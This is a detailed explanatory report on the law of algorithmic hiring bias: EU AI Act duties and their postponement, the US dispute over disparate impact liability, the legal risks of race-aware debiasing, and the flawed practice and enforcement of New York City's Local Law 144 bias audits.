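A listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, which means using personal data to evaluate, for example, their work performance or behaviour. The screener does this, so it is high-risk.

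The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's amended text. Before selling the screener, the developer must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The developer must also have a risk management system, technical documentation and instructions for the employer, and must design the screener so that people can oversee it effectively.

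The developer of a hiring tool then assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor, and registers the tool in an EU database. The employer must follow the tool's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The employer must also tell workers' representatives before using such a tool at work, and tell applicants that the tool is being used to help make decisions about them.

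The Act does not set a maximum disparity, so a developer could run every required check and still sell a screener with an impact ratio of 0.70. What counts as discrimination still depends on the EU's equality directives. A developer that checked only the number of women in its training data might miss that past managers had underrated those women. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but delays in writing them were one reason for postponing the rules.

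### The fundamental rights assessment

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not apply to ordinary private employers, so if a city council and a supermarket bought the same screener, only the council would have to complete the assessment.

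The council would have to describe how it would use the screener, for how long and how often, whom the screener would affect, and what specific harms it might cause them. The council would also have to explain how humans would oversee the screener and what it would do if the harms occurred, including how people could complain. It would then notify the national regulator of the results.

This would catch some problems that the developer cannot see, such as a shortage of female applicants in that city. But the duty is to identify risks, not to measure outcomes. Amsterdam went further with Smart Check. It tested the model on past applications and then on live ones, and the live test revealed the reversed bias. An assessment finished before first use would have relied on the encouraging results from past applications.

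### Using sensitive data to test for bias

A European developer may need applicants' ethnicity to test for ethnic bias, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Under the GDPR's ordinary rules, the developer could therefore compare how the screener treats men and women, but the same test by ethnicity or disability would require an exception.

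The AI Act supplies one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process these data to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also protect the data, limit who can see them, not pass them on, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

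The exception covered only providers of high-risk systems until amendments widened it in 2026. Before the amendments were adopted, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to keep the strict necessity test and define the scope clearly (National Law Review, 2026). Their caution is understandable, since a database of applicants' ethnicity could be used to discriminate against them. But deleting the data once a bias is corrected makes it harder to check whether the bias has returned.

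The exception permits testing but does not supply the data needed for it. A developer that has never collected applicants' ethnicity must ask for it, infer it, with the errors described earlier, or test with invented applicants.

### Why the European duties have not started

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems less than a week before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay first among eight changes that companies should prioritise.

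The delay could also exempt more systems from the duties. If a high-risk system is already on the market before the duties start, the Act generally covers it only if its design later changes significantly. A developer that sells the screener in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore avoid the data and bias requirements for that system. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline, so a council could not rely on this exemption indefinitely.

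Once the duties apply, national regulators will be able to demand documents, order a developer to correct the screener, or remove it from the market. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. Public bodies that enforce equality law will also be able to obtain the developer's documentation. This may help the rejected woman more than a fine would, because she needs evidence and would receive none of the money.

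### What a rejected applicant can claim in Europe

The GDPR gives job applicants some rights against automated rejection. Article 22 protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Employers may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. When an employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

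Article 22 plainly applies if the employer lets the screener reject people without further review. It probably does not apply if a recruiter seriously considers each application and treats the score as one piece of evidence. The case is harder if the recruiter merely approves the screener's list, though the EU's highest court has held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily.

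Where Article 22 applies, she can also request meaningful information about the logic involved. She can claim compensation for any harm, including distress, that she suffers because the employer broke the GDPR. But Article 22 regulates how the employer decides, so a biased decision with proper human review might still satisfy it.

The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Anyone will also be able to complain to the regulator about a breach. But the Act creates no right to damages, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. New product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 cover software, but they don't provide compensation for discrimination alone.

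Her main route to compensation is therefore the older law on equal treatment. To shift the burden of proof to the employer, she must present facts that raise a presumption of discrimination, and an explanation of her own rejection may not be enough. The most useful facts would be the selection rates of 40% and 28%. Unless the employer volunteers them, she will need a regulator, an equality body or a court to obtain them.

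## The legal dispute over liability for unintended effects

Most algorithmic bias is unintended, so a law that forbids only intentional discrimination, like the one in Texas, seldom reaches it. Disparate impact law can also cover unintended effects. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) calls it the main legal framework for addressing such disparities. The paper points out that software has no intentions, and that an opaque model reveals little about its builders' intentions. The US Justice Department argues that disparate impact law, as federal agencies have applied it, pushes employers into deliberate racial discrimination.

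### The case against liability

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, gave the department's fullest statement of this view in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026). The office was answering a question from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas.

The office's reasoning begins with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which forbids the government to discriminate by race. A neutral law doesn't violate that guarantee merely by affecting one race more than another. Nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than others, so nearly every employer risks a claim. An employer can defend its requirements in court at great expense, or try to avoid a claim by evening out its selection rates, which is easiest if it considers applicants' race. The government may not order employers to consider race,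 and the office concludes that it may not pressure them to do so either.

In the office's view, the Uniform Guidelines increase the pressure on employers to adjust whom they hire. To show that scores predict job performance, an employer must document 34 items that the guidelines treat as essential. An employer without a statistician might well find it cheaper to change its hiring.

The Supreme Court has expressed similar worries. In *Wards Cove*, it warned that if statistics alone could prove a claim, racial quotas would be the only practicable option for many employers. In 2015 it confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but said that liability for a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), it reinterpreted a section of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had amended to forbid discriminatory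 results, holding that the section imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

The Office of Legal Counsel would read Title VII the same way, as a means of detecting probable intent. It would still allow some disparate impact claims, but with three limits:

1. Business necessity: the employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be job related, and only practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.
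2. Causation: the applicant must identify a specific practice and show that it caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. The applicant must allege facts that support this from the start of the lawsuit.
3. Alternatives: the applicant must prove that another practice would cause less disparity and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

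The employer with the hypothetical screener would easily satisfy the first limit, because three-quarters of the people the screener advances can do the job, compared with half of all applicants. Under the second limit, the rejected woman would have to make plausible claims about selection rates that only the employer knows.

The third limit is less of an obstacle with software than with a written exam, because an expert can train many alternative models and test them on the same data. The two invented models compared earlier, for example, were equally useful but had very different impact ratios.

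If the gap were racial, however, the opinion would expose an employer to legal risk whichever of those models it chose. Refusing the equally good model with the smaller gap could be evidence of intentional discrimination. But the opinion also says that neutral actions intended to alter the racial balance are intentional discrimination, so choosing that model because of its smaller gap could also be unlawful. The office accepts that race-based measures may remedy specific past discrimination, but an employer choosing new software usually has no such discrimination to cite.

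The constitutional argument is also weaker for sex than for race, because courts apply their strictest test to racial classifications and a less demanding one to classifications by sex. The opinion does not address age discrimination claims, because age has no comparable constitutional protection.

### The case for liability

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, law professors at Washington University in St. Louis and Columbia University, published a reply in November 2026. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the office misdescribes the doctrine, that Title VII does not require employers to hire in proportion to race, and that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also argue that both the Commerce Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment gave Congress the power to enact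 the doctrine.

The three-step claim supports their first point, since a disparity creates liability only if the employer cannot justify the practice or refuses a suitable alternative. An employer can also respond to a disparity without considering anyone's race, by dropping a requirement that doesn't predict performance. *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* (2026), a briefing from the National Women's Law Center, gives the example of credit checks for jobs that have nothing to do with credit. Such checks may exclude women and people of colour more often, but dropping them helps every applicant with a poor credit history.

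The text of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 is the strongest evidence for this side. Under the Act, an employer is liable if a practice "causes a disparate impact" and the employer "fails to demonstrate" that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The office's presumption that tests are job related would relieve employers of a burden that Congress expressly placed on them. A presumption that covers SAT scores in general also fits poorly with the words "for the position in question".

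The office relies largely on the 2015 housing case for its weaker version of business necessity, but the Fair Housing Act does not contain the wording Congress used in 1991. The office cites *Wards Cove* for its strict test of alternatives, but the 1991 Act requires the law on alternatives to be as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided that case. The office also has an older source for this test, a 1988 opinion that only four justices joined.

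*Griggs* is also a problem for the office, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that this finding was doubtful, given the timing of the company's tests and its segregation of jobs by race.

Kim and Johnson seem to have the better argument about what the statute means. The outcome of the constitutional question is harder to predict. NWLC considers *Callais* irrelevant because the case concerned voting. Banks and colleagues want disparate impact law to survive, but they fear the Court's reasoning will be applied beyond voting. They see no obvious reason why less explicit laws could justify race-conscious action if Congress's clear instruction to consider racial effects in voting could not. Five weeks after *Callais*, a majority of the Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution" in an unsigned order.

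### What the federal actions change

The opinion followed Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It also directed them to reconsider pending cases and court-approved settlements, and to explore whether federal law could override state versions of the doctrine. The Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rule for recipients of federal funds in December 2025. The Education Department dropped its standard for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

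Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC has stopped investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, its only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that may be biased. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reports that the agency also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record. According to the law firm Ogletree, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected that a final rule rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The agency does not appear to have issued the rule by early December.

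The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. From 1977, the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. Since 21 July 2026, it has stated that the Act does not provide for one.

The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that, under the new wording, a neutral criterion violates the Act only if it functions as a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected characteristic. If a lending model learns to mark down customers of certain shops and therefore refuses more Black applicants, the lender complies under the CFPB's reading unless someone used the shops with the intention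 of disadvantaging Black applicants.

The CFPB's position has more statutory support than the office's position on Title VII, because the credit Act never mentions disparate impact. The Supreme Court said in 2015 that people can sue over unintended effects under an antidiscrimination law if its wording covers what an action leads to as well as the motive behind it. The credit Act's phrase "on the basis of" does not clearly refer to consequences. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs* and later amended it several times without removing the effects test.

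Courts will decide for themselves whether the law imposes liability for unintended effects, since they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. That weakens the new regulation, but it also means supporters of the effects test cannot rely on the old one. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the change. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two other organisations filed a second lawsuit in October 2026.

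| Federal action | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14281 (April 2025) | Federal agencies stop enforcing disparate impact law where they can | Statutes, court precedents and state laws |
| Opinion on Title VII (9 June 2026) | The position of the EEOC and other executive agencies | Private lawsuits over jobs, including those over age |
| Opinion on credit law (12 June 2026) | The executive branch denies that the credit Act covers disparate impact | The courts' power to disagree |
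| Regulation B (21 July 2026) | The credit regulation rejects the effects test | Mortgage claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state lending laws |

The Justice Department overstates the effect of its opinion when it says that businesses can now use aptitude tests and similar tools without fear of violating Title VII simply because outcomes differ. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and courts can still apply *Griggs* and the 1991 Act. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) cautions that the opinion doesn't free employers to stop monitoring selection tools for unintentional bias.

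Applicants have still lost an EEOC investigation that could have obtained the employer's selection data for them at no cost. They must file a charge with the agency before suing under Title VII, and without an investigation they must find a lawyer willing to take a case based on little evidence.

States can still enforce their own laws, and Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May 2026 by adding protection against discriminatory effects. But opponents are making similar arguments against the states. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate impact rule, claiming that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the constitutional argument succeeds, it could limit state laws as well as federal ones.

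### Ricci v. DeStefano

The leading case on correcting a racial disparity arose from written exams that the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters seeking promotion in 2003. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates, well below four-fifths. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion were white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, and a group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

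The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters in 2009, by five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. Poor impact ratios were not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less impact. The Court found no strong evidence of either.

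The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci* to show how disparate impact law pushes employers into racial discrimination. But New Haven, the employer in that case, lost, so Title VII already forbids the response the office fears, except where the employer has strong evidence against its own test. The office answers that employers feel this pressure even when they would not be liable. New Haven is a good example, but one case does not show how often this happens.

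The Court did not decide whether the Constitution permits even the exception it had described. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

The office's first limit would make the exception much narrower. If nearly every test counts as job related, an employer will rarely have strong evidence that it faces liability, so it can rarely justify a correction based on race.

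### How a developer may use race to reduce a disparity

The legal risk of a correction depends on where race enters the process. Changing individual scores carries the most risk. An employer could raise the invented screener's impact ratio to four-fifths by lowering the cut-off for women alone, but the 1991 Act forbids employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

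A court might have to decide whether a résumé score is a "test", but ordinary disparate treatment law would probably forbid a separate cut-off anyway. A similar objection applies to a model that uses race as an input when it scores applicants, since two people with identical records could receive different scores.

Training with group data is less clearly unlawful. A developer can reweight past cases by race, as Amsterdam did by nationality, and still produce a model that never receives an applicant's race, so two applicants with identical records get the same score. Kim argued in 2022 that race-aware methods of removing bias do not classify people by race and should not trigger the strictest constitutional test. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang were more pessimistic in 2020, concluding that courts would probably treat most methods of algorithmic fairness as affirmative action. Banks and colleagues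 also think that a court following *Ricci* could regard reweighting as racial discrimination, because the employer retrains the model to change the racial result.

Choosing between race-blind models, as in the searches for less discriminatory algorithms, carries the least risk of the three. The developer uses race only to compare the models' results, so race affects neither the training of a model nor any applicant's score. Title VII also requires such a comparison, since the only way to tell whether an alternative is less discriminatory is to compare its effects with those of the original.

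The choice may still be open to legal challenge if the developer makes it for a racial reason. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a race-neutral admissions policy at a selective Virginia high school, which left the policy in place. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that such a policy can be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the school's racial make-up. The Office of Legal Counsel has adopted this reasoning, but a majority of the Court has not.

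Timing also matters, because the Court said in *Ricci* that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven acted after candidates had studied for months and taken the exam. A developer who compares models before selling one takes nothing away from identifiable people, but an employer that scores the applicants for a vacancy, dislikes the racial result and switches models looks much more like New Haven.

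A developer can defend a correction more easily if it also fixes an error that matters regardless of race. If the health algorithm predicted illness instead of cost, the hospital could defend the change to a patient of any race, because the algorithm would better identify who needs care. A less accurate model whose only advantage is a smaller racial gap is harder to defend.

The EEOC withdrew its affirmative action guidelines effective 6 July 2026, so employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). A supporter of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*, expects the EEOC to sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact claims. Such a case could bring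 the constitutional question before the courts.

### Whether accuracy can justify almost any model

Even if disparate impact law survives, it may not restrain accurate models, an objection Barocas and Selbst raised in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). Developers build models to predict a target, so they can usually produce the statistics that the business necessity defence requires.

Such proof may establish little. For example, evidence that the hypothetical screener beats random selection does not explain why it rejects capable women more often than capable men.

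Such statistics are even less informative when the measure a model is trained to predict is itself biased, as managers' past ratings may be. A court can detect this bias only if it asks how the employer measured good performance.

The Uniform Guidelines require an employer relying on a statistical link between scores and performance to fully describe the outcomes it used and how people observed, recorded and evaluated them. The Office of Legal Counsel cites this requirement as an example of excessive detail. It may be excessive for a written test, but it is probably the most useful requirement in the guidelines for a machine learning model, and rescinding the guidelines would remove it.

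Some disparities would remain even with an unbiased target. Banks and colleagues observe that in the civil rights era, unjustified barriers often caused both errors and disparities, so removing them made selection more accurate and more equal. A modern model can become more accurate by detecting real differences in wealth, schooling or health, which may increase disparities. Disparate impact law gives courts little guidance on how much accuracy an employer should give up to reduce these disparities, or which disparity to reduce when reducing one increases another.

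The doctrine also protects only the groups that legislators have listed. Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, whom Banks and colleagues quote, note that an algorithm can sort people by browser preference or apartment number. If the people it rejects share no protected characteristic, discrimination law generally doesn't protect them, even if the rule is arbitrary.

### Whether algorithms are easier to examine than people

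Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein are more optimistic in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They point out that human decisions are also opaque. A recruiter who rejects a woman may lie about the reason or not know it, and nobody can rerun the decision with only the applicant's sex changed.

People who build an algorithm have to choose explicitly what to predict, which past cases to use and which variables to include. If the law requires companies to keep records of those choices, along with the data and the finished model, an investigator can test each choice. The investigator can change one applicant's sex and score the application again, or retrain the model with a different target and see who gains.

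The studies of the health algorithm and of tax audits support this, because the researchers could test other prediction targets and see how the selection changed. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with human recruiters measured a racial gap but could not show why a recruiter rejected a particular applicant.

But the health and tax studies depended on good records, which the Barcelona agency lacked. Colorado's new Act will not require employers to keep such records, and in California an applicant can see the data only after bringing a claim. The Office of Legal Counsel's second limit would worsen this by requiring applicants to allege in detail how the software caused a disparity before they could see the evidence.

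Better records would also leave Barocas and Selbst's objection unresolved. Even if they showed that the invented screener rejects capable women more often than capable men, a court might still excuse it as a useful predictor. Records could help most with finding a less discriminatory alternative, because an expert with the training data could build other models and measure whether a fairer one performs as well.

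## How New York City's mandatory bias audits worked in practice

New York City requires some employers to publish selection rates, which a rejected applicant would normally struggle to obtain. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial hiring software.

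### What the law requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that the law applies to screening at any stage and to jobs associated with an office in the city. It does not apply to software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply. The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendors that build the tools.

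An auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The city does not license or approve auditors. Employers and vendors pay for the audits, so the fee evidently does not count as a financial interest under the rule.

The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but need not report them by age or disability. The employer must then post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group, the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool.

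Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and the notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out. However, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that an employer need not offer a human review unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

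Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that continues for a year can cost at most $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant.

Local Law 144 allows an employer to use a tool even if its audit result is poor. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.30, change nothing and still comply, although the figure might help someone sue the employer under ordinary discrimination law. The department enforces only the audit and notice duties, and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

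### One audit worked through

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates, as with the invented screener. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

Suppose a tool scores 2,000 applicants whose race the employer knows, and the employer interviews the 200 with the highest scores:

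| | White | Asian | Black | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,200 | 370 | 400 | 30 |
| Scored above the median | 624 | 185 | 180 | 11 |
| Scoring rate | 52% | 50% | 45% | 37% |
| Impact ratio in the audit | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Interviewed | 144 | 35 | 20 | 1 |
| Interview rate | 12% | 9.5% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Impact ratio for interviews | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.87 for Black applicants, which is above four-fifths. Yet it interviews only the highest scorers, where the gap is much wider than around the median, so it interviews Black applicants at less than half the rate for white applicants. The audit would be accurate and would follow the rules, but it uses the median as its cut-off, and this employer's cut-off is much higher.

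The employer may also leave out the ratio of 0.71 for Native Americans. The rules allow an audit to exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Native Americans make up 1.5% here. The exclusion has a statistical reason, since one more high score among the 30 Native Americans would raise their ratio to 0.77. But the same groups are small in most companies' data, so audits tend to exclude them repeatedly.

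Now suppose another 400 people applied without giving their race. The auditor must report how many there were but leaves them out of the ratios. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much such applicants could change a group's rate. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom scored above the median, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true rate could be as low as s/(n + x) or as high as (s + x)/(n + x).

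The scoring rate for Black applicants could be as low as 180/800 = 22.5% or as high as 580/800 = 72.5%. With the white rate held at 52%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1.39. These extremes assume that all 400 people in the unknown group are Black and that they all scored low or all scored high, which is very unlikely. An auditor could narrow the range by also publishing the unknown group's scoring rate. If 200 of the 400 scored above the median, the lowest possible rate for Black applicants would be 180/600 = 30%, and the lowest ratio 0.58. The law does not require auditors to publish the unknown group's rate, though they already have the scores needed to calculate it.

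Pooling can conceal an employer's results even when everyone's race and sex are known. Suppose one company uses a tool to select 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, while another uses the same tool to select 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The second company's impact ratio is 0.60. Together, the companies selected 600 of 1,200 men and 560 of 1,200 women, which gives a ratio of 0.93. Both may publish that pooled figure. An employer can rely on pooled data if it contributed some of its own or is using the tool for the first time, even if the other companies were hiring for different jobs.

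### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to search for audits and notices as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students examined the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
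| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The researchers drew their sample mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. They also included employers already found in a pilot search for audits, so 5% probably overstates how common audits were. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

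The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tool, or given one too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have been in breach because they had never heard of the law, were using a tool while still looking for an auditor, or had commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public sees no audit on an employer's website and cannot tell whether the employer has complied.

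The difficulty comes from how the law defines the tools it covers. Two companies can buy identical software, and only one will need an audit, because its recruiters give the score more weight than anything else. Neither applicants nor researchers can observe how much weight recruiters give a score. The employer makes the first judgement about whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it.

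Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One other company had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. Another employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its software.

The narrow definition was partly the result of lobbying. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Vendors and other businesses wanted the city to keep the test, and the city did.

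### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had an audit among them.

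Just over half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. By contrast, Wright and colleagues found only nine low ratios among the 386 in their 13 distinct reports. The two results can be reconciled because, if 2.3% of all ratios are low and they occur at random, a report with 30 ratios, about the average in the earlier study, has about an even chance of containing at least one. Some of the low ratios may also reflect chance in small groups.

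Missing data cast more doubt on the favourable results. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Using the limits described above, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%. An applicant can therefore infer little protection from a published ratio of, say, 0.9, although neither figure estimates how many tools were biased.

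The city forbids auditors to fill these gaps by inferring race or sex. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that some did so anyway. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women, because about half of the US population is. That assumption makes it impossible to tell whether the tool favours men.

When an employer has too few real records, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no standards. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores usually produce similar rates for every large group, even if the real tool does not.

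The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find this date in 86% of the audits. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Most of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group, which used a different comparison group when it combined data. Several companies that used tools from the vendor HireVue also published some identical figures. Pooled data might explain the matches, but readers could not confirm this from the audits.

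The published audits may also not represent the tools in use. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, as Wright and colleagues report. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. A company that fears a discrimination lawsuit more than a city fine can rationally withhold a bad result. The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact cases may since have weakened that motive without removing it.

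Even a complete and accurate audit would be of limited use to most applicants. None of the reports the students found explained the results well enough for someone to decide whether to apply. An applicant who learned that a tool had an impact ratio of 0.75 still wouldn't know whether the company's human recruiters were fairer, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

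### Auditors and the clients who pay them

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Most had some commercial interest in a larger market for audits, yet they broadly agreed that the law was seriously flawed. Their accounts cover only its first six months.

They disagreed about what independence requires. Some saw no conflict in advising a client on how to reduce bias and also auditing its tool. Others thought an auditor should only measure and report, and two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Two said that being paid by the client could itself compromise an auditor's independence. Some early audits were done by another department of the employer's company, which the city's guidance plainly rules out.

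Even an honest auditor depends on the client for data. The employer is legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them, citing trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement. The rules also allow some choice over which records to use. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that made a tool look excellent, though the published summary is supposed to explain any limits on the data.

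Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether each tool had "passed" its standards, even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients whose tools failed may not have published the results.

The interviews also gave some evidence of benefits. Auditors described clients who at first insisted that a bad result must be a mistake and later accepted it. Others said the audit had led companies to document their systems for the first time and discuss how staff used them. These changes could reduce bias without appearing in any published ratio, but nobody has measured whether they did.

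### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mainly on complaints, whereas bank supervisors inspect lenders regularly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective.

The state's auditors called 311, the city's public helpline, and posed as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (DCI Consulting Group).

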